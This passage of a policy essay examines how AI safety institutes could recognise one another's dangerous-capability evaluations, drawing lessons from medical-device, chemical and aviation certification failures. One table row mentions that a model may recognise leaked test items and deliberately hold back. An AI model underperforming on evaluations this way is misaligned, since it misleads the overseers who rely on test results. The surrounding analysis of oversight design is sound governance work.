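Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), a company that makes devices such as pacemakers can have one audit instead of separate ones for Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US. The programme began as a pilot in 2014 and has been fully operational since 2017.

The auditors are mostly private companies. The regulators assess them together before approving them and continue to check them afterwards, partly by watching them work. The manufacturer chooses and pays an approved auditor, who examines the manufacturer's quality system against the international standard ISO 13485 and the rules of each country where the manufacturer sells devices. Each three-year cycle has a full audit at the start and a smaller one in each of the next two years.

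The auditor grades each fault from 1 to 5. If it finds a grade 5 fault, more than two grade 4 faults, or signs of fraud or a danger to public health, it must tell the regulators within five working days, well before the final report.

Each regulator in the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) decides how to use the audit report. Canada has required most device makers to take part since 2019, while the FDA accepts the audits in place of its routine inspections but still does its own when it suspects a problem. MDSAP is the most useful model for private AI evaluators such as Irregular, because it lets several governments approve a private tester together without agreeing on what to do with its findings. But companies choose their own auditors, as they did under Gujarat's old audit system, so an AI version would work better if regulators assigned the evaluator.

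| System | What members accept | Whom they assess first | Main limits | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Acceptance of Data | Safety tests of chemicals | National programmes that monitor laboratories | Common test methods and good laboratory practice | Yes |
| EU–US medicines agreement | Factory inspections | Medicines inspectorates | Some products excluded; either side can still inspect | Yes |
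| Common Criteria | Certificates for IT products | National certification bodies | Ceiling on the level recognised; national-security exception | No |
| MDSAP | Audits of device makers | Private auditing organisations | Each regulator decides how to use the audit | No common treaty; each regulator acts under its own law |

### Why parts of the 1998 agreement never worked

The medicines agreement was a second attempt. In 1998, the EU and the US had signed a mutual recognition agreement with annexes for six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medicines and medical devices. The annexes for telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility worked well, but those for electrical safety, medicines and medical devices never became fully operational.

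For medicines, the agreement gave the FDA three years to decide whether the inspectorates of the EU's then 15 member countries were equivalent to its own, but the FDA didn't finish in time. Equivalence was a demanding test because a very good inspectorate could still work differently from the FDA. In 2012, Congress let the FDA recognise a foreign inspectorate capable of inspections that met American requirements, which was a more practical test.

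In electrical safety, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, insisted on approving European laboratories through its own procedure. The Europeans thought this defeated the purpose of the agreement. American manufacturers also had little to gain, because the EU already let makers of most electrical goods declare their own products safe.

The safety agencies had to carry out commitments that trade negotiators had made. If a foreign inspector missed a contaminated drug, Congress would blame the FDA rather than the officials who had wanted cheaper exports. Mutual recognition succeeded in sectors where there was less risk to life and engineers already used similar tests. AI agreements could go wrong in the same way if a ministry signed them for diplomatic success while the institute's technical staff had doubts about their foreign partners.

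### What trade law and the AI Act require

Article 6 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to accept the results of other members' conformity assessments "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own. This applies only if the accepting member is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance that a product meets its rules. Members may first consult on whether the foreign bodies are competent, and verified compliance with international guides, for instance through accreditation, counts as evidence of competence. The article also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks.

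Article 6 would rarely force an AI institute to accept foreign test results. If no accreditation or common method existed, an authority could reasonably say it wasn't satisfied with a foreign capability test. The agreement also covers only goods, and it is unclear whether a model that customers use over the internet is a good or a service. Few countries have binding capability requirements for models in the first place.

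Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets assessment bodies in a non-EU country do the work of notified bodies, the organisations that EU countries authorise to assess certain high-risk AI systems. The EU must first have an agreement with that country, and the foreign body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Those requirements include independence, competence and confidentiality.

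Article 39 allows the EU to recognise a foreign testing body, as in the example of the American helmet laboratory. A Japanese company authorised under it would assess an AI system against EU rules, not Japanese ones. The article doesn't apply to dangerous-capability evaluations of general-purpose models, so it couldn't give a British test of GPT-6 Astra official standing in the EU.

### Whether any AI institute has to accept another's result

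No published agreement obliges an AI institute to accept another's test results. The institutes have signed many documents on working together, but these cover sharing information and improving methods.

The UK and the US signed the best-known agreement on AI safety testing on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary of the memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluations, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. They also intend to share information, but only as national laws and their contracts allow, so a developer could use its contract with one institute to keep a result from the other. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, said the institutes would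 work together "seamlessly" but did not mention accepting each other's results.

A broader technology agreement followed in September 2025. In the *Memorandum of Understanding*, published by the White House, the two governments say they intend to advance the partnership between their institutes, partly by working on best practices for measuring AI models. They also say the memorandum creates no legally binding obligations. Either government can end it by giving notice, and it then ends after 180 days if they can't agree on a date. The memorandum was to take effect only alongside substantive progress on a separate economic deal, so a trade dispute could hold up cooperation on AI testing.

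The UK's newer agreements are similar. Under its agreement with Australia, the two countries' institutes will share research findings and information about advanced AI, and may exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The wording of the renewed partnership with Canada comes closest to mutual recognition. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes plans for compatible standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate AI security practices. But recognising a company's practices is quite different from accepting a test of its model, and the two countries have only agreed to explore coordinated evaluations.

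The international network of institutes commits its ten members to even less, and leaves each free to ignore another's findings completely. Their *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the network as a forum. The members plan to work towards common best practices for testing. They may carry out joint tests and share the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate", so each member decides what to share. They also plan shared approaches to interpreting tests, which would help an official compare two reports.

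*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) goes further and suggests that the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute recognise each other's evaluation results. The two bodies could also agree on who evaluates which systems, and align their methods so that each could recognise the other's risk measurements. Each would still set its own risk thresholds. The paper recommends starting with a specific memorandum between the two institutions and leaves the detailed terms to others.

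Britain and the EU already recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories under their post-Brexit trade agreement. Their strengths in AI are complementary, since the UK institute has more testing experience and the AI Office can demand access to models. Any agreement between the two would have to openly address the risk that a company would stop sharing models with the UK if every bad result automatically became evidence for a regulator in Brussels.

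### What a first agreement would need

A first agreement among AI institutes could be legally non-binding, like the Common Criteria arrangement, which has lasted for decades. Institutes could sign such an agreement much sooner than their governments could ratify a treaty, but it would still have to specify what its members accept.

The agreement could begin with only one kind of test, such as simulated attacks on closed computer networks, where software can confirm whether the attack succeeded. The AI Security Institute reports that France's national institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. Answering those questions would also help members choose the agreement's scope. Members would accept only the measurement, such as a success rate at a stated computing budget, and each would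 decide what the result meant for its own thresholds.

The duty to accept results should be stronger when a model succeeds at a task than when it fails. Members could agree to accept that a model had broken into a network once they had the logs and another team had reproduced the attack. They would accept a failure only as evidence that the model didn't succeed with that set-up and budget. A ceiling like the one in the Common Criteria could limit the duty to accept failures to minor updates of well-understood models. For a large jump in capability or a result near a threshold, each member could still decide whether one test was enough.

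A common protocol would fix the minimum computing budget, the number of attempts, the handling of final test items and the information in the report. The network's 2026 guidance is a useful starting point, but it leaves out tests of AI agents, which this first agreement would need most. Members have said their next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. Because methods change quickly, the protocol would need a version number and perhaps a review every six months. A small technical group should have the power to make minor changes, since the protocol would soon be out of date if every member had to approve every change.

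An institute's results would count only after it had passed an entry assessment showing that it could do the test. Assessors from other members could watch a live evaluation and then give the institute several private reference models with known abilities. If a joint team assessed each institute once, as in the OECD system, the network's ten institutes would need only ten assessments, compared with 90 if each institute assessed all the others separately. The duty to accept an institute's results would begin on the date it passed and wouldn't cover earlier tests. The OECD repeats its assessments every ten years, which would be far too slow for AI; once a year would be more reasonable.

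**Confidentiality.** Members would have to agree who could see a report, the logs and the test items, and whether they could pass them on to a regulator or an intelligence agency. Developers should know these rules before testing begins. If a developer refused to let an institute share enough detail, the institute could still use the result at home, but other members wouldn't have to accept it. Developers would therefore have a reason to agree to sharing, because a recognised test could spare them several others. The agreement should also say in advance which dangers justify breaking the normal rules, because a member that saw evidence of an urgent danger couldn't realistically be expected to do nothing.

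Any member should be able to repeat a test without first proving that the original was flawed. It would have to share its result and set-up with the institute that did the original test, so that both could find the cause of any disagreement. A member that refused to accept a result should notify the other members. The OECD encourages companies to report countries that reject studies, and the AI agreement could have a similar procedure. Otherwise, members might claim to honour the agreement while quietly repeating every test.

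If an institute broke the protocol or lost its independence, any member of the agreement should be able to stop accepting its results immediately. A panel of other members could then decide within, say, 30 days whether the suspension should continue. Members should also be able to suspend acceptance of just one type of test, because an institute with a problem in its biology laboratory might still be good at testing cyber capabilities.

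### Objections to cross-border recognition

Governments may be unwilling to share enough about their tests for others to rely on them. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but didn't disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that institutes do their most sensitive evaluations separately, because sharing the details with more people makes a leak more likely.

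This is a good reason to exclude classified tests from recognition, but not to exclude all tests. An institute can share a harmless simulated network with its partners even if it keeps a second one secret. It can also pass on a warning from a classified test without asking anyone to accept the finding. For sensitive reporting, the UK and Canada plan to use the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which also includes the US, Australia and New Zealand. A country that received a warning this way could test the model itself.

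The national-security exception is a harder problem. In the Common Criteria, it covers products that will protect classified information, a small part of the market. Almost every dangerous-capability evaluation concerns national security, so the same exception in an AI agreement could let members refuse any result they disliked. It might be better to let members refuse without giving reasons but require them to record each refusal. Other members would then notice if one accepted only favourable results about its own companies.

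Rivalry is a greater threat, because an institute that can't get the models can't produce results for others to recognise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to demand models. In September, there were reports that the institute wouldn't get new OpenAI and Anthropic models to test. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

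The reason seems to have been political. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the British institute new models before release, but had since changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) carried the story and said that the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. If the report is right, one government interrupted another's testing by asking developers to withhold their models.

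A recognition agreement can't remove this risk, but it can give developers a stronger reason not to interrupt access. If the results of a British test also counted in Canada, Japan and Australia, a developer that withheld its model would face questions from all of them. The members could also agree that a developer's refusal of access in one country would be a reason for closer scrutiny in the others. Such an agreement would work better with the US as a member, since most leading developers are American. Without the US, the other members could still test models after release, when anyone can get access, but that would be too late to influence the release.

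Recognition might also encourage developers to look for the easiest tester. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call this regulatory venue shopping and see consistent rules as a way to prevent it. Without consistent rules, recognition makes the problem worse, because one lenient institute's report is accepted in every market. When three institutes tested the same model's reading in 2024, their scores had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If ten institutes' scores on a dangerous capability varied that much and followed a normal distribution, the lowest would on average be about 7 points below the mean (1.54 × 4.7). A developer that could choose its tester, or show only the best of ten reports, could make its model look considerably safer than it was.

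A common protocol would reduce the spread in results, but the agreement should also stop developers from choosing the lead tester. Members could assign that role in turn or by lot, and require developers to disclose every test of the same model by any member. If two competent institutes disagreed, the higher score should count until they found out why.

The most serious objection is that one institute's error would spread to every country that relied on it. Suppose an institute tests 100 dangerous models and misses 20 of them. If nine other institutes accept its results, all ten countries will wrongly clear those 20 models. Even a less skilled second institute could catch many of them if it worked differently. An agreement could require two tests with different methods whenever many members planned to rely on a result that cleared an important model. This would still take far less work than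 ten separate tests.

The objection also assumes that all ten countries would otherwise have done their own tests. Suppose an institute's full evaluation costs $500,000 and the network wants results on 30 models a year. If each of the nine other institutes repeated 35% of the tests, the proportion the OECD used for pesticides, the repeats would cost about $47 million a year, nearly five times CAISSI's budget. Without recognition, many countries would probably rely on the developer's own results or make no assessment, and neither would protect them from error.

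Members would still need to know who had relied on which result. The agreement could require each institute to keep a list of the members that had accepted each of its reports, and to tell them within a few days if it found a mistake. If the scoring software used for an important test turned out to be faulty, every affected authority could reconsider its decision instead of learning of the fault by chance months later.

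## When reliance should end

An authority should stop relying on a result when the model, or what people can do with it, has changed too much since the test. It should stop relying on a tester when it has good reason to think the tester is careless or dishonest. Changes to models are predictable, so the authority can plan for them when it accepts a result. Dishonesty is harder to foresee, but past failures in other industries suggest where to look for it.

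### When a result goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the assumptions behind it and to expire automatically when an important one stops being true.

"Below threshold" reports go out of date fastest. A model that couldn't break into a test network in March may manage it in June with a better prompt, even though the model hasn't changed. A successful break-in stays good evidence as long as the same model is available. A developer that claims retraining or new safeguards have removed the danger should have to show this with a new test.

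| Change | Why a "below threshold" result may no longer hold | Possible trigger for a retest |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Further training can add abilities | Any change to the weights |
| New tools | An agent with a web browser or subordinate agents can do more | Any tool that the evaluator's set-up lacked |
| Weaker safeguards | A test with safeguards on covers only those safeguards | The developer removes a filter, or someone finds a way round it |
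| Larger computing budgets | Success may keep rising beyond the budget tested | Likely attackers can afford twice the budget tested |
| Better elicitation | The same model may now succeed where it failed | Anyone raises this model's score, or a similar model's, by five points |
| Leaked test items | A later model may recognise the test and hold back, or have memorised the answers | Any item appears in public |

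A leak of test items doesn't affect the old result if the model finished training before the leak. It mainly spoils the next test, so the evaluator should have replacement items ready.

The computing trigger should depend on prices as well as tokens. Suppose an evaluator stopped testing at 100 million tokens because a small criminal group could afford no more. If the price per token halves, the same group can afford 200 million, and the test no longer covers what the group could do.

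### Writing the conditions into an acceptance

An acceptance could identify the model by a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. It would also list the tools, safeguards and computing budget used in the test, and require the developer to report any change to these before releasing it to customers. The acceptance would lapse if the developer failed to report a change.

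The authority shouldn't depend entirely on the developer's reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring of fast-changing things, such as how a model behaves when outsiders use it. The authority could send the public version of the model the same few hundred harmless prompts every day and investigate if the answers suddenly changed.

Developers release models too often for evaluators to run a full evaluation after every trigger. For a small update, the evaluator could first rerun a fixed sample of tasks and do the full evaluation only if the score rose. A short rerun will detect only a large jump, so a new generation of model should always get the full evaluation.

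An acceptance also needs an expiry date in case everyone misses a trigger. Suppose an authority acts if a model breaks into more than 50% of a set of targets, and the evaluator reported 30%. Different testers' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and better elicitation adds about 3 points a month. If the authority wants a margin of two standard deviations, the result should expire after:

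(50 − 30 − 2 × 5) / 3 ≈ 3.3 months

If the evaluator had reported 42%, no margin would be left, and the authority should ask for a second test before accepting the result. The authority could estimate the monthly gain by having someone retest an old model with the latest methods every few months.

When a result lapses, anything that depends on it should lapse too. If a developer used the tested model as the reference for a newer one under the EU Code's exemption for similarly safe models, the authority should also reconsider the newer model.

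### How IT-security certificates handle updates

Under the Common Criteria scheme, which has faced the same problem, a certificate covers only the version the laboratory evaluated. When the maker changes the product, it can send the certification body an analysis of what the change affects. If the body agrees that the change is minor, such as a new menu layout, it extends the certificate to the new version. A major change, such as a new way of checking passwords, requires a new evaluation, but the laboratory can reuse its work on the parts that stayed the same.

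The maker can also have the laboratory test an unchanged product against newer attacks, which is equivalent to retesting an AI model with better elicitation. Certificates normally expire after five years, which would be far too long for AI.

The written analysis is the hardest part to apply to AI. An engineer can often show that a firewall's menus don't affect its encryption, but nobody can yet inspect a model's new weights and show that extra training in customer service left its hacking ability unchanged. An AI developer would therefore have to show by testing that a change was minor.

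The EU's version of the scheme can let a maker release an urgent security patch first and have it assessed afterwards. AI authorities should allow the same for stronger safeguards. Otherwise a developer might delay a useful fix to avoid voiding its test results.

### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Conditions and expiry dates don't help if the original result was false. In the early 1970s, US regulators largely relied on chemical companies for safety data, and the companies often hired private laboratories to produce it. The largest, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) in Illinois, carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35 to 40% of all the tests in the country's private laboratories.

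IBT's staff replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it, and invented body weights. IBT also let a client change its conclusions. When IBT described one of Monsanto's chemicals as "slightly tumorigenic" in a draft, Monsanto asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT agreed. The manager who oversaw these studies had come from Monsanto and later returned there.

In 1976 the FDA noticed inconsistent data in a study by Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) and began to examine the lab's other studies. Many pesticides that regulators had approved on IBT's data then needed lengthy retesting, according to EPA (1983). A court convicted three former IBT officials of fraud.

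The FDA proposed rules for good laboratory practice in 1976 and issued the final version in 1978, according to Peterson's *FDA GLP Regulations*. The Environmental Protection Agency followed in 1983. Under these rules, laboratories must keep their raw data, and staff not involved in a study must check it. The OECD's system for sharing chemical test data depends on similar principles.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

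Under EU law, makers of high-risk medical devices could choose and hire a private "notified body" to check their work. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, hired TÜV Rheinland of Germany. TÜV examined PIP's design documents and quality system, but didn't have to test finished implants.

PIP filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel and hid it during audits. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. In that time it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP sold around a million of the poor-quality implants worldwide.

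Doctors noticed the first visible sign, which was that the implants ruptured abnormally often, as DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021) reports. In 2010 the French authorities discovered the industrial silicone. PIP's accounts had contained a clue for years, because the company had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and none at all in 2004.

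Courts then had to decide how much TÜV should have done. The EU court held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might break the rules, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the checks existed to protect patients, but that national law determined when patients could claim compensation.

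France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, applied this test in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023). It held that the missing gel purchases justified an unannounced visit. Auditors from TÜV's French subcontractor, who had grown closer to PIP over time, had also found serious, repeated faults in sterilisation and complaint handling, but had played them down and recommended keeping the certification. The court allowed victims outside the EU to claim as well.

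In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland replies that PIP deceived it too, as the criminal courts had found, and that it suspended the certificates as soon as the fraud came out. In January 2024, Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reported that a court had ordered TÜV to compensate 605 of 1,319 claimants. TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years.

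### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers do much of the certification work on their own aircraft. Boeing employees called authorised representatives did this work on the FAA's behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that this arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. According to the House committee's report, quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing didn't class MCAS as safety-critical and played down how new it was, to avoid more FAA scrutiny and pilot training. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Boeing was also under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo.

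The earliest warning came in 2016, when an authorised representative raised concerns within the company, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but didn't pass them to the FAA, Business Jet Traveler reports. Outsiders learned of the danger only after two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash and the EU's regulator did so a day later, both before the FAA. The EU's regulator did its own review and test flights before it let the MAX fly again. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The law also gave the FAA more control over who does delegated work and banned managers from interfering with the people who do it.

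### GVK Biosciences

Makers of generic medicines usually have to show that their products reach the blood in much the same way as the originals. Many hired GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, India, to run the studies that test this, and European regulators accepted the results.

At least ten members of GVK's staff falsified volunteers' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's activity, between 2008 and 2013, according to GMP News' *Data Integrity*.

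The first warning was an anonymous email from a former employee to regulators in May 2012. The Wire's *There's No Romance in This Story of Fudged Clinical Trials* reports that French inspectors found the allegations about one trial highly credible, and in 2013 advised other regulators to check GVK's data for suspicious patterns or similarities. They inspected GVK again in May 2014 and found fabricated electrocardiograms in nine trials. GVK said that it had followed its procedures and couldn't be blamed if healthy volunteers had similar readings (Scrip's *Fudged ECG Reports*).

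domain-b's *EU regulators disapprove GVK Bio's clinical trials* (2014) reported that France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg had suspended 25 medicines while the EU was still investigating. The European Medicines Agency's *GVK Biosciences* (2015) then recommended suspending about 700 products, counting each form and strength separately. The agency had no evidence that any of them had harmed patients or failed to work, but it could no longer trust the data behind them.

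### Warning signs to monitor in AI testing

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | What an authority could monitor in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Results that are too similar | GVK's electrocardiograms | Copied transcripts, or success rates that vary less than chance allows |
| Records that don't match the claimed work | PIP's gel purchases | Computing bills and token counts |
| Announced visits only | TÜV's audits of PIP | Whether the evaluator can supply the logs of a randomly chosen run the same day |
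| Staff pressure and buried concerns | Boeing | Confidential reports from staff, and the reasons people leave |
| Changes nobody examined | MCAS | Model hashes, and daily prompts that reveal unreported changes |
| Conclusions softened for a client | IBT and Monsanto | Every draft that the developer saw, with its comments |

Results can be suspiciously steady even when each one looks plausible. Suppose an evaluator reports ten batches of 25 runs on a model that succeeds 40% of the time. Batches would average ten successes, but fewer than half would contain exactly 9, 10 or 11. If the runs were independent, the chance of all ten batches falling in that range would be about 1 in 2,400. There could still be an innocent explanation, such as software that reused the model's earlier answers, but the evaluator would have to find it.

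The FDA more recently found a similar pattern at the Indian company Raptim. Its data contained nearly identical results for supposedly different skin donors, according to *FDA uncovers significant data integrity concerns* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Computing bills are the AI equivalent of PIP's gel purchases. If an evaluator reports 200 failed runs that each used a full budget of 100 million tokens, it should have been billed for 20 billion tokens. A bill for only 3 billion would mean most of the runs were much shorter than reported or never took place. This check takes little effort and reveals nothing about the test items. The authority should get the figures directly from the company hosting the model, unless that company is the developer, which has an interest in the result.

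Pressure on staff is harder to measure, so the authority needs a way for an evaluator's staff to contact it in confidence. GVK identified its whistle-blower partly from a name in the properties of a PDF attached to an email, then went to the police. An authority that receives documents should remove identifying information before showing them to anyone.

These four cases are all known failures, so they don't show how often honest evaluators display the same signs. Suppose 2% of evaluators are dishonest, and 80% of the dishonest ones and 10% of the honest ones show a particular sign. An evaluator that shows the sign has only a 14% chance of being dishonest. That is enough to justify an unannounced inspection, but not enough on its own to end the relationship.

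### How to withdraw reliance

If an evaluator makes an honest mistake, the authority should suspend only the tests that the mistake affects, much as an accreditor can. The EU directive that applied to PIP also called for proportionate measures. A notified body could restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate, unless the manufacturer fixed the problem.

Dishonesty justifies a wider suspension. European inspectors found falsified heart recordings in only some of GVK's studies. But the falsification was systematic, lasted at least five years and involved many staff, so the European Medicines Agency doubted the site's data in general. An AI evaluator that fabricated runs in a cyber test should likewise lose recognition for its biology tests until an investigation clears those tests.

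The authority then has to find every decision that relied on the evaluator. According to RAPS, EU countries set out after the GVK inspection to identify every approved or pending medicine that depended on the company's studies. About 300 products stayed on the market because other data supported them. The same sorting would work in AI. Results that an independent team has reproduced can stand. The authority should retest the rest, starting with widely used models that were reported as below the threshold but scored close to it.

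If nobody knows when an evaluator's work went wrong, the review should cover all its work since it last passed a reliable check, such as a test with reference models. During the review, the authority could let a useful model stay available with stronger safeguards. European regulators made a similar allowance for medicines that patients couldn't do without, and gave the companies 12 months to supply new data. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, which is a reason to demand more evidence before accepting a clean result on an open-weight model.

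**Notice.** Other authorities need to hear about a suspension quickly, because they may be relying on the same evaluator. The World Health Organization publishes notices of concern about laboratories with serious problems. According to RAPS, it said one notice would stay active until someone had done a new study. A notice about an AI evaluator could state the affected tests and dates, whether the fault made scores too high or too low, and what the evaluator must do to end the suspension. It shouldn't include details that would help an attacker.

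Authorities act on one another's suspensions. *Bioequivalence trials for the approval of generic drugs in Saudi Arabia* examined 51 studies that the Saudi regulator had rejected for known reasons. More than 40% were rejected because of a problem with the study centre, such as a suspension by the FDA or the European Medicines Agency.

**Appeal.** An authority that relies on another's notice could spread a mistake, so the evaluator must be able to see the evidence against it and reply. Companies asked the European Medicines Agency to re-examine its decision on seven of the GVK medicines, and one of the seven came off the suspension list. People who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal. The suspension should normally stay in force during the appeal, because a dishonest evaluator could otherwise keep clearing models for months.

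### Who is liable

The PIP litigation suggests a reasonable rule for AI. An evaluator shouldn't be liable just because it missed a danger, since every test misses some. It should be liable if it claimed to have done work it hadn't, or if it ignored evidence that something was wrong, such as a tool that failed in every run. The developer would remain responsible for its model's safety, and the authority for its own decision to accept the result.

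Too much liability would also cause harm, because an evaluator that could lose everything over one missed danger might call every borderline model dangerous or stop testing. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. The EU directive required notified bodies to have liability insurance, unless the state took on the liability or did the inspections itself. AI authorities could require the same, though the court in the PIP case held that compulsory insurance didn't in itself give patients a right to compensation.

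### Whether authorities would really withdraw

Sceptics may say that these procedures will rarely matter, because an authority won't drop an evaluator it depends on. When one laboratory does more than a third of a country's private toxicology tests, as IBT did, suspending it could hold up hundreds of decisions. Withdrawal can also cause political disputes. India called off trade talks with the EU in response to the GVK suspensions, though it later agreed to resume them.

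Authorities do sometimes withdraw anyway. The FDA has removed laboratories from its medical-device scheme, and the European Medicines Agency has since recommended suspending medicines tested by another Indian company (European Medicines Agency's *Synchron Research Service*). But those regulators had many other laboratories to use. An AI authority might have only two or three evaluators that can do a particular test, so its threat to drop one would be much less believable.

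It is best for the authority to keep some testing capacity of its own. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, took this view in *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024). It favoured more support for independent auditors, but said that the federal government should also learn to do evaluations itself, as a backstop.

This capacity can be fairly small. Suppose an authority gets 24 results a year from one evaluator and would need three months to replace it. Six results would be due in that time. If two of them involved a large jump in capability or a score near a threshold, the authority's own team would have to complete two full evaluations in three months. The other four could wait, or the authority could require stronger safeguards for those models in the meantime.

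The team would have to keep testing even when nothing was wrong, or its methods would soon be out of date. It could spend most of its time on spot checks, which would also help the authority notice when an evaluator was failing. Small countries could share a team, as long as they agreed in advance whose tests came first.

Expertise isn't enough if managers can ignore it. The FAA sometimes overruled its technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. An authority should therefore require managers who overrule its testers to record their reasons.

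An authority's testers also need access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute has the staff, but developers have been able to withhold new models from it. An authority should secure access for its own team before it agrees to rely on another evaluator's testing, because a developer has much less reason to grant access once the authority depends on outside results.
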